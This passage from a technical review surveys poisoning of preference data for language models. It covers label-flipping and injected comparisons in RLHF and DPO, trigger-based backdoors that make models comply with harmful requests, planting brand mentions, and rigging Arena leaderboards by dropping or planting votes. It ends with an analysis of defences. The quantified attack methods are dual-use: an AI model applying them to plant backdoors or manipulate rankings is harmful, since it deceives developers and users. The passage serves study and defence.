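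A reward model that ranks the target first might still not lead a policy to produce it, so RLHF was also run with a randomly chosen target response. With clean labels, the policy chose that response less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1%, 3% and 5% of the labels raised this rate to 93%, 93.5% and 99%, respectively. The smallest fraction flipped was 1%, so the test doesn't show whether 0.3% would be enough to change the policy.

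The attacks were less successful on simulated robots, where each outcome is a sequence of 30 movements and the simulator's own reward determines the labels. In the Hopper environment, promoting the worst outcome had a success rate of over 60% with 5% of labels flipped and about 90% with 10%. In Reacher and Walker, the success rate was just over 50% with 10% flipped. A typical outcome beats about half of the others, so these attacks lifted the worst outcome roughly to the middle of the ranking. In Atari games, the best attack reached a success rate of nearly 50% with 5% of labels flipped. Demotion was somewhat easier on the robots, and in Hopper it almost always succeeded with just 1% of labels flipped.

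Wu and colleagues compared a neural reward model with a linear one on Amazon product reviews. The attack on the neural model succeeded 60–70% of the time when 1% of the preferences were poisoned and every time at 5%, while the attack on the linear model needed 10% to succeed every time. The neural and linear models had similar accuracy on clean test data, at 92.3% and 91.5% respectively, but the neural model fitted every clean training label and the linear model fitted only 92.3% of them. The neural model may have been more vulnerable because it could fit the flipped labels and still fit most of the others.

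### Changing a whole class of outputs

An attacker may want a model to keep mentioning a brand, or to write longer answers, whatever the user asks. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the brand attack by injecting comparisons. They tried to make a model mention each of six companies and groups, including Coca-Cola and Pfizer, either favourably or unfavourably. They did this with two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

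Researchers added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to the 349,000 in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, for poisoning rates of about 1% and 4.6%. Most of the poisoned comparisons favoured a fluent answer that mentioned the target with the intended sentiment over an ordinary rejected answer or one that mentioned the target with the opposite sentiment. The reward model was Flan-T5 XL, which has 3 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the targets and sentiments.

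| Held-out comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people on ordinary pairs | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Prefers a planted answer to the answer people preferred | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would therefore see no sign of the attack. The second row is also a fairly demanding test, because the planted training data never compared these answers with ones people preferred.

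Baumgärtner and colleagues then used best-of-N to train Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model. For each prompt, the model generated 32 answers and was then trained on the one that the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if the share of test prompts that produced the mention the attacker wanted rose during training and reached at least 10%. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. Favourable mentions appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six targets on HH-RLHF and for four on SHP. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3%.

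Both the language model and the reward model contributed to these results. The planted answers also entered the data that first trained the language model to respond, where they made up 2.3% of the examples for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. Best-of-N can select only from what the language model writes, and every attack succeeded when that model already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its samples. The poisoned reward model also had an effect, since a clean one ranking the same answers rarely picked the planted kind until most of the answers were of that kind.

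Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make answers longer. Their method, RankPoison, flips comparisons in which the longer answer lost. It avoids pairs with a large reward difference, to preserve the model's safety, then selects those with the greatest difference in length. They used LLaMA-7B and a larger version of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with about 330,000 comparisons, and flipped 5% of the labels.

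After reward modelling and reinforcement learning, RankPoison raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.10% of prompts. That figure was 57.09% when Wang and colleagues instead flipped randomly chosen comparisons in which the longer answer had lost. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with random choice. Across the poisoning rates tested, from 1% to 20%, RankPoison lengthened answers more than random choice at every rate except 1%. The main results are single figures with no spread across repeated runs.

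With poisoned labels, the reward model preferred the longer answer in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5% with clean labels. The attack therefore mainly removed the model's preference for shorter answers, but this was enough to make the policy's answers about 36% longer.

### Poison tied to a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a phrase the attacker chose. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to some prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and flipped the preference labels for those prompts. They used DPO to train three models of about 7 billion parameters each on 42,537 comparisons.

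One experiment compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping those for which a DPO model trained on clean data implied the largest reward difference between the two answers. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for answers from Llama 2 7B models trained for five passes through the poisoned data.

| Labels flipped | Random choice | Selected by reward difference |
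|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 selected flips did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. The figures are noisy, since the rating for random flips fell by half a point when the rate rose from 4% to 5%, but the gap between selected and random flips at 0.5% is larger than that. The gap also depends on long training. After two passes, the ratings at 0.5% were only 2.09 for selected flips and 1.99 for random ones.

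Selecting flips this way requires a clean model similar to the developer's. Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no overlap between the comparisons selected for Llama 2 and those selected for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top selections at the 0.5% rate. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train might therefore do little better than choosing at random.

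The broadest test, *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), attacked 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, again using DPO instead of a separate reward model. In one attack, 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons contained a trigger and a preferred answer that mentioned a target such as Tesla. The trigger increased how often the target was mentioned by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by only 0.7 in Yi-1.5-9B.

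The same poisoning rate could have very different effects even within one model. In Llama-3-8B, the frequency rose by 86 points for one target and by 6 for another. Changing only the trigger changed the increase from about 5 points to 97. Stating the poisoning rate a model can withstand is therefore misleading without specifying the attack.

The effects also spread beyond the planted prompts. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used two years as triggers for unhelpful answers. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 when a prompt contained either year. It was also low, at 28 and 32, for prompts containing the next two years, which never appeared in the training data.

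They compared DPO with four related methods that also train a policy directly, poisoning HH-RLHF and measuring how far a public reward model's score fell when the trigger was present. The average fall for Llama-2-7B was 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, a method designed to overfit less. The other three fell between 27.6 and 28.6, including rDPO, which was designed for noisy labels. However, IPO's scores on prompts without the trigger also moved further from those of a clean model, by about 12 points compared with 6.5 for DPO, which makes its advantage less clear.

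### How the effect grows with the rate

Fu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two targets. They report a log-linear relation between the poisoning rate $r$ and the frequency $f$ of the target. For Phi-2 and Tesla, for example, the fit is

$$\log f = 93.94\,r - 7.22$$

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 2.6. For Llama-3-8B and a politician's name, the slope is 182.83, which means each point multiplies the frequency by 6.2. Five of the six fits have an $R^2$ of at least 0.89, and the sixth has an $R^2$ of 0.71.

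At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their equation predicts a frequency only 1.1 times its value without poison in the first case and 1.2 times in the second. Most of the growth comes at higher rates. This is almost the opposite of their conclusion that even a tiny amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour.

The equation can't hold over the whole range either. The fit for Llama-3-8B and the politician gives a frequency above 100% once the rate exceeds 2.7%. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the fit gives 6.5% at a rate of 3%, whereas the main experiment measured an increase of 65 percentage points. The form of the relation is also unclear. Fu and colleagues say that both axes of their chart are logarithmic, but a straight line on such a chart would mean that frequency grows as a power of the rate, which is a different equation. It is safer to conclude that the effect rises with the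 rate, and faster than proportionally in part of the range.

### Later models and training in several stages

All the experiments on separate reward models described so far predate 2025. The 2025 conference papers by Pathmanathan et al. and Fu et al. mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024. Kusaka et al. partly replicated the length attack with DPO in 2025 (see the previous section). *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) extends preference poisoning to models that generate images.

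In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained more recent language models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and then trained it with either DPO or a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They added a trigger to randomly chosen prompts and flipped the labels, then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger.

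For Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning only the DPO data worked on 92.8% of test requests at a rate of 1.5% and on all of them at 2%. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even at 5%. It is unclear which model this second result comes from, because the paper labels the chart Qwen3 1.7B but also describes that model as completely resistant to a stronger attack that succeeds in the same chart. In a separate test on Llama-3 8B at a 3% rate, the reward model's trigger also hardly affected the answers.

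This is probably because a reward model can only score answers that the policy produces. A model that has learned to refuse almost every harmful request rarely produces a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce. In support of this, the attack became effective on the larger models when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples. The poisoned refusal examples had little effect by themselves, because later training on clean preferences brought compliance back to nearly zero. Best-of-N training was similarly limited by how often the model already mentioned the target.

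The result of the 2026 experiment seems to conflict with the 93% success that Wu and colleagues reported after RLHF with 1% of labels flipped, but the two attacks had different goals. Their attacker wanted a particular response that appeared in the training data, while the 2026 attack had to make the model comply with harmful requests it had not seen. The two results therefore don't show that newer models are generally more robust.

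The DPO result also shows that the poisoning rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same part of HH-RLHF and found that randomly flipping 1% of the preference labels had little effect on Llama 2 7B. The two experiments differ in their models, training settings and measures of harm, so it's hard to tell which difference matters most.

There is no consistent evidence that larger models are safer. In the attack that planted mentions, Fu and colleagues found an average increase of 8 points for the Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 78 for the one with 14 billion and 54 for the one with 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, planted mentions decreased slightly between 6 and 9 billion parameters. A second attack poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback to lower the quality of answers, and its effect on the Qwen-2.5 models grew with each increase in size, from 16 to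 33 points. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to much larger models.

### Do the measured rates match the theory?

For linear rewards, the number of flips depends mainly on how strongly the clean data oppose the change. The experiments broadly fit this account.

Answer length differs within most comparisons, so the clean data strongly constrain the weight a reward model gives it. Suppose the model's only feature is which answer is longer, and people prefer the longer answer in 41.5% of comparisons, the same rate as the clean reward model in RankPoison. An attacker would then have to flip $50 - 41.5 = 8.5\%$ of the labels to reach a tie. Wang and colleagues roughly reached a tie by flipping 5%, but they chose pairs with unusually large differences in length, which should give each flip a larger effect. The calculation uses the reward model's predictions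 in place of the labels, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

A single output appears in far fewer comparisons. Suppose 150 comparisons contain the target or a near-duplicate, which lost every time to a fairly typical opponent. Flipping 90 of them produces 90 wins and 60 losses, putting the target ahead of a typical output. With 300 such comparisons, the same 90 flips would leave the target below a typical output. This adds a condition to Wu and colleagues' explanation, because near-duplicates give the attacker more useful labels to flip, but any left unflipped count against the target.

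A trigger is different because it is part of the prompt, and features of the prompt alone cancel out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A backdoor therefore requires a feature that combines the trigger with a harmful answer. That feature is zero throughout the clean data, like the unused feature in the earlier example, so relatively few planted comparisons should be enough to create the backdoor.

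Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip 25% of the labels with selection to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Randomly flipping half of the labels leaves no information about what people preferred. In the linear model, flipping a quarter of the labels can have the same effect along the reward direction if the reward differences in those comparisons are on average twice as large as in the whole dataset. Selecting the comparisons with the largest differences makes this plausible.

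The agreement is still only qualitative. A stronger test would be to compute the required number of flips from a model's fixed features, train with slightly more and slightly fewer flips, and check whether the predicted change appears. A follow-up test would do the same while training the features as well.

### Count or fraction?

For linear rewards, an attacker must poison a fixed share of the comparisons if the clean data test the target feature, but may need to poison only a fixed number if the clean data don't test it. The experiments above can't show whether this also holds when training changes the features, because when researchers raised the poisoning rate within a dataset, they also raised the number of poisoned comparisons. The table shows the approximate numbers for some of the results.

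| Experiment | Clean comparisons | Altered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, one target output | 30,000 | 90 | 0.3% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected flips | 42,500 | 212 | 0.5% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, random flips with DPO | 42,500 | 640 | 1.5% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 44,000 | 2,000 | 4.6% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | 349,000 | 3,500 | 1% |
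| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | 330,000 | 16,500 | 5% |

*Best-of-Venom* provides the closest comparison, between reward models trained on poisoned versions of HH-RLHF and SHP. SHP received 75% more planted comparisons, but its poisoning rate was less than a quarter of HH-RLHF's. The two poisoned models preferred the planted answers about equally often, in 88% and 90% of cases, but the clean SHP model already preferred most of those answers. Measured in log-odds, poisoning shifted the preference by about 3.2 on HH-RLHF and 1.6 on SHP. This fits better with clean data diluting the poison than with the count mattering more than the rate, but the datasets differ in too many ways to settle the question.

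The length of training matters too. With plain gradient descent, a batch size of $b$ and a learning rate of $\eta$, one planted comparison moves the parameters of a linear reward by $\eta(1-p)z/b$ on each pass through the data. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in this expression, so if a feature is missing from the clean data, the total change in its weight depends on the number of planted comparisons and how often training repeats them. The result can differ with other optimisers.

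Yang and colleagues interpret Nika and colleagues' results as showing that an attacker needs to inject a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset. But the bounds that grow with the dataset's size are upper bounds, so they don't show that the attacker needs that many.

Researchers reported in 2025 that planting a backdoor during pretraining, where models learn from ordinary text instead of comparisons, took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents as models and datasets grew. To test whether the same holds for preference data, one could add the same 500 poisoned comparisons to clean datasets of 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 comparisons, then repeat the experiment with the poisoned share held at 1%. The test should include both a trigger absent from the clean data and a common feature such as length, because the theory predicts different results for them.

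How much a larger dataset helps also depends on the attacker. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators produced a safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four dishonest ones could alter nearly 6% of it. If the same 70 people labeled a dataset ten times as large, those four could still alter the same share. But an attacker who can submit only a few hundred comparisons through fake accounts controls a smaller share as the dataset grows, so more clean data should protect the features it covers.

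## How few votes change a published ranking?

Removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, the ranking site now called Arena. Those two models were almost tied, so the swap needed only a tiny change in their scores. Raising a model by 15 or 20 places required adding thousands of votes to a dataset of about 100,000.

These rankings use the simplest form of the Bradley-Terry model, with one score per model. A vote's feature difference is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other model.

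### Dropping the most influential votes

To test whether dropping a small share of the votes can change the top $k$ models, Huang and colleagues start with the closest-scoring pair that has one model inside the top $k$ and one outside it. They use influence to find the votes that most help keep the higher model ahead, drop those votes up to a chosen share of the total, and refit. If the order hasn't reversed, they try the next pair. The table shows the fewest removals they found that changed first place, and includes two sports datasets for comparison.

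| Ranking | Judge | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
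| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Lower places on Chatbot Arena could be just as fragile. Removing three votes changed the top 5, and removing one changed the top 10 or the top 20.

The true minimum number of votes may be even smaller. The influence formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$ compared with the one derived earlier. If the code also has this factor, the search gives too little weight to the most surprising votes and may miss smaller sets. The refits are exact either way, so the reported changes are still valid.

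MT-bench was the most stable of the language-model rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, mostly graduate students. But the version judged by a language model was also more stable than any of the crowdsourced rankings, so the expert annotators can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes near-ties less likely.

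Another test supports the idea that near-ties make the leader easy to change. When Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader, instead of two. When they deleted every vote involving the second- to fifth-placed models, the number rose to 63.

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, one of the leading GPT-4 models lost to a much weaker model. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the same answers, and it rated the losing answer as clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

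However, the method favours votes with large residuals, so it will tend to select upsets even when every vote is honest. If a strong model beats a weak one 80% of the time, one vote in five should go to the weak one. A site that deleted these votes as errors would exaggerate the strong model's lead.

### Rank changes and score changes

LMArena displays scores on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Its open-source ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with a sample ranking based on votes released in July 2025. The models in fourth to ninth place score between 1,079 and 1,067. Adding 11 points to the ninth-placed model's score would lift it to fifth, although its chance of beating a previously equal opponent would rise only from 50% to 51.6%. The same increase would not change the second-placed model's rank, because it trails the leader by 26 points.

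The number of votes needed to change a rank depends heavily on how close the neighbouring models are, so it is a poor measure of how far the scores themselves can move. If two nearly tied outputs swapped order in a reward model, a policy trained with the usual penalty would barely change, because the difference between their rewards would be close to zero before and after.

### What confidence intervals cover

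A 95% confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if the site collected a new random sample of votes from the same population. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this by removing 1% of the votes at random, 100 times per dataset. The leader never changed in eight of the nine datasets, and in the ninth, Chatbot Arena, it stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials. Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader than removing deliberately chosen ones.

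Confidence intervals also don't protect a ranking when someone deliberately chooses which votes to remove. Huang and colleagues repeated their check, this time counting a model as tied for first unless another model's interval lay entirely above its own. They then had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change the set of leaders on Chatbot Arena. On Search Arena they had to remove only 25, fewer than the 61 needed to change the single top-scoring model, because any model entering or leaving the tied group counts as a change.

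More votes narrow the intervals but don't reduce the effect of altering a fixed share of the data. Suppose two evenly matched models have been compared 10,000 times. The interval for their fitted difference is about ±0.039, and adding 100 wins for one of them shifts the difference by 0.020, well inside the interval. With a million comparisons, the interval shrinks to ±0.0039, but adding 10,000 wins still shifts the difference by 0.020, about five times the interval's half-width.

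The calculation behind the intervals usually assumes independent votes, but one person may vote many times. The intervals also treat the mix of prompts and models as fixed.

Confidence intervals are still useful for deciding which differences in rank to ignore. Using a method it announced in November 2025, LMArena shows a "rank spread" next to each model's rank by score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed its lower limit. In the sample ranking, OpenAI's o3 is fourth by score, but its rank spread among the ten listed models is 2 to 9.

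Arena also relied on intervals in its 2025 reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of its testing practices. The critics had submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1,069 and 1,054. Arena answered that the intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is a reasonable defence of the scores, but it means noise alone can separate identical models by several places.

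### Planted votes

On a public site, outsiders can add votes but not remove them. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated adding votes to a public LMArena dataset with about 100,000 votes and 55 models. They tried to raise each model in turn, and the table shows the largest gain any model made.

| What they added | Limit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Votes chosen by refitting the scores each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
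| Votes chosen by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Votes on prompts that suit the target | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies and then favourable prompts | Both limits | 45 places |

With the first method, 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten places. Smaller gains took far fewer votes, and a model could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000, or 2% of the dataset. The simple rule took 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. The slower method picks the vote that helps the target model most at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best final rank.

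The best predictor of a model's gain from planted votes was the number of models scoring up to 50 points above it. This again suggests that large changes in rank partly reflect closely spaced scores.

Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size and found that planting the same share of votes gave about the same gain. They made the larger datasets by resampling existing votes. Repeating every vote equally often leaves the Bradley-Terry fit unchanged, so the result is close to what the mathematics guarantees. They didn't try to change models' rankings on the live site, where the main text ranking has more than 5 million votes. Planting votes there at the same 2% rate would take about 100,000 votes.

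Other simulations needed fewer votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that about a thousand votes for or against a target could alter an offline copy of Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the number of votes needed depends on how far the target has to move and how close its rivals are.

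### Why votes on other pairs matter

If the site picks pairs at random from 55 models, only 3.6% of pairs include any particular model, so most of an attacker's votes would be on pairs that exclude the target.

Suppose A and C have each won 50 of their 100 comparisons with each other, B leads C 60–40, and nobody has compared A with B. The fit puts B ahead of A by 0.405. If someone adds 20 wins for C over B, that record becomes 60–60 and all three models tie, even though none of the added votes involve A.

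The fit still has to reproduce A's 50 wins against C, so A's score rises with C's.

In the electrical network described earlier, a vote for C over B acts like a current that enters at C and leaves at B, and every other terminal's voltage changes by an amount between the changes at those two. To first order, A's score therefore never falls relative to B's or rises relative to C's. Such a vote helps A's rank most when B is just above A and C is far below it.

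However, direct votes are usually more efficient. In every Chatbot Arena reversal that Huang and colleagues found, all the removed votes involved at least one of the models that swapped places.

### Added models and chosen prompts

Adding copies of a model raises the rank of a target that does unusually well against it. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. The gains reflect both departures from the Bradley-Terry model and noise in the copied results.

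Adding ten copies is also a large intervention. The average model in the dataset took part in about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies add about 36,000, over three times the limit on planted votes.

Existing models already have a similar effect on each other. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one developer's family of models could shift another model by one to four places in the ranking of the remaining models. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced some of these shifts but not all. LMArena argues in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that comparisons with unlisted models are worth keeping because they still provide information about the listed ones and reduce the variance of their scores.

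An attacker can change a ranking without voting dishonestly, by choosing which prompts to vote on. For each target model, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which it ranked highest, then added copies of existing votes in that language. As few as 500 added votes could change a model's rank. But they allowed languages with only 20 votes, so some targets may have ranked highly by chance, and copying those votes thousands of times would exaggerate the effect. Gains did tend to be larger when the chosen language had fewer votes, which supports this explanation. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, though, because grouping prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics still gave gains of up to 14 places.

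### Safeguards for public rankings

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and a system for detecting malicious users when its developers worked on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The paper concludes that these and further measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest verified accounts and checks for users whose votes consistently help one model. They would prevent people from viewing many comparisons without voting, because an attacker can do this to wait for useful pairs. An attacker could still avoid detection by spreading votes over many accounts or manipulating only some of them.

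These measures don't address copies or favourable prompts. The simplest safeguard against copies is to limit how many similar models a developer can submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also called for a cap on the number of versions submitted at once, according to The Decoder. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several versions before release. In its 2025 reply, Arena estimated that this adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that fresh votes gradually remove the advantage. In the sample ranking, 11 points were enough to move a model from ninth to fifth. The policy partly addresses this by marking such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and no model enters the ranking with fewer than 1,000 votes.

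Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the fit itself. They rank the models by win rate and give wins by the model at rank $r$ a weight of

$$(1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

so that wins by weak models count for less. With $\beta = 0.75$, the largest gain from ten copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average model's best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They prefer this setting, although $\beta = 0.5$ reduced both figures, to 10 and 2.63, and stayed closer to the original ranking. They tested the weights only against added copies.

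One suggested defense against attackers who choose their prompts is to group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. This would stop many votes in one language from dominating, but rare kinds of prompt would count as much as common ones, and a few votes in a small group could have a large effect.

Collecting more votes mainly helps with noise. In May 2026, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the rankings would include votes on comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, to narrow the intervals and stabilise ranks faster. The new voters favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model they had been using. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. It can correct these biases because it knows where each answer appeared and which company made each model, but it has no record of voters' motives.

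Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that better separate strong models, and having mediators review the answers. They also suggest running the data-dropping check before publishing a ranking. If removing two votes changes the leader, the site could report a tie.

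## Which defences limit the effect of bad comparisons?

Limiting how much any one person or comparison can contribute is the most dependable defence, because it works whatever data the attacker plants. Removing comparisons that the model fits badly can help against random errors, but it did much less against the targeted flips that Wu and colleagues tested, and it can also discard honest minority opinions.

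Injected comparisons produce the target $w^*$ when they satisfy the stationarity condition $\sum_j (1-p_j)z_j = g$. A developer can defend against them by reducing the number of terms in the sum, the length of each $z_j$ or the size of each residual $1-p_j$, or by increasing $g$ through the penalty.

### Limiting the total push

Suppose an attacker controls $a$ annotators, each annotator contributes at most $m$ comparisons, and no feature difference $z$ is longer than $R$. Injecting a comparison adds $z$ times a residual smaller than 1 to the gradient, and flipping a label changes the gradient by $z$. In both cases, the attacker changes the gradient by at most $amR$ in total. If the clean loss has curvature of at least $h$ in every direction, the estimate moves by at most $amR/h$.

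In the 60–40 example, one injected comparison with a feature difference of −20 removed A's lead. If the developer discards every comparison whose feature difference is longer than 1, the attacker needs twenty comparisons to remove it. Shortening long feature differences instead of discarding them would distort the fit. With a true weight of 1, people prefer the output with two more units of a feature 88% of the time. If the developer records that difference as one unit, fitting to these comparisons alone gives a weight of 2.

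Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators, having several judge each pair, and taking the majority verdict. If 6% of annotators are dishonest and the developer assigns pairs at random, the dishonest annotators will outnumber the honest ones on about 1% of pairs when three annotators judge each pair, and on about 0.2% when five do.

Those figures understate the risk on close pairs, where one planted vote can decide the majority. If honest annotators prefer A 60% of the time, one planted vote among three raises B's chance of winning from 35% to 64%. Majority voting also exaggerates honest preferences. With three honest annotators per pair, a 60–40 preference becomes 65–35, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0.405 to 0.610.

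A per-person cap also works only if the developer can tell when several accounts belong to the same person, because otherwise an attacker with a hundred fake accounts gets a hundred times the allowance.

### Stronger regularisation

With a penalty on parameter size, an attacker needs more injected comparisons to reach a large target parameter. In the 60–40 example, setting $\lambda = 24$ roughly doubles the curvature, and reversing the difference to −0.405 then takes 75 ordinary wins for B instead of 50. The penalty also shrinks the difference fitted from honest data alone, from 0.405 to 0.204.

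However, B still needs exactly 20 wins to draw level, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the difference is zero. A penalty towards zero therefore limits how large a planted preference can become, but in this example it doesn't protect the order of the two items.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose annotators mistakenly reverse each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the outputs. If the correct label favours A with probability $p$, the recorded label favours A with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a 60–40 preference is recorded as 58–42 on average, and the ordinary fit gives a reward difference of 0.323 instead of 0.405.

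rDPO, one of the methods in the poisoning experiments described earlier, corrects the loss itself. If $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary loss, it uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on the correct labels, so the fitted difference returns to 0.405. Conservative DPO (cDPO) instead uses $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z) + \varepsilon\ell(-z)$, which lowers the difference further, to 0.257.

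*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) relates both methods to the exact likelihood of the recorded labels. The loss for this likelihood is $-\log(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p)$, where $p$ is now the model's probability for the recorded verdict. Minimising this loss also recovers 0.405 in the example, but it treats surprising verdicts very differently. The table gives the factor that multiplies $z$ in each comparison's push when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

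| Model's probability for the recorded verdict | Ordinary loss | rDPO | cDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

rDPO makes every comparison push harder, including planted ones. This is harmless when flips are random, because they cancel out on average. But if an attacker flips ten of A's sixty wins, the record becomes 50–50, and all three methods return a tie.

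The exact likelihood gives some protection against extreme comparisons. If someone adds the comparison with a feature difference of −20, the best fit stays at about 0.51, the value this method gives for a 60–40 record without that comparison. However, the loss is no longer convex and has a second minimum at exactly zero, so gradient descent that starts at zero stays there.

### Removing comparisons

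*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* assumes that the attacker flips at most $K$ labels and that the developer knows this limit. Its method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ comparisons with the longest feature differences, since flipping those would change the gradient most. A feature difference has the same length whichever output won, so an attacker who only flips labels can't change which comparisons Trim-K deletes. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

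For log-linear policies, let $s_j$ be $\beta$ times the $j$-th longest feature difference. With $N$ comparisons, the average gradient under Trim-K differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{K+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}{N} + \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first term bounds the bias from deleting data, and the second bounds the effect of flips that survive. But without trimming, $K$ flips change the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j/N$, which is smaller than the formula's bound, so the formula can't show that trimming helps. Trimming helps when the deleted comparisons have roughly the same average gradient as the others, because the actual bias is then far below its bound.

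In the main experiments, the attacker flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons from SHP. Damage was measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a policy trained with DPO on clean labels. When the attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. These results are close to a best case for the defence, because it ranks pairs by the same score as the attack.

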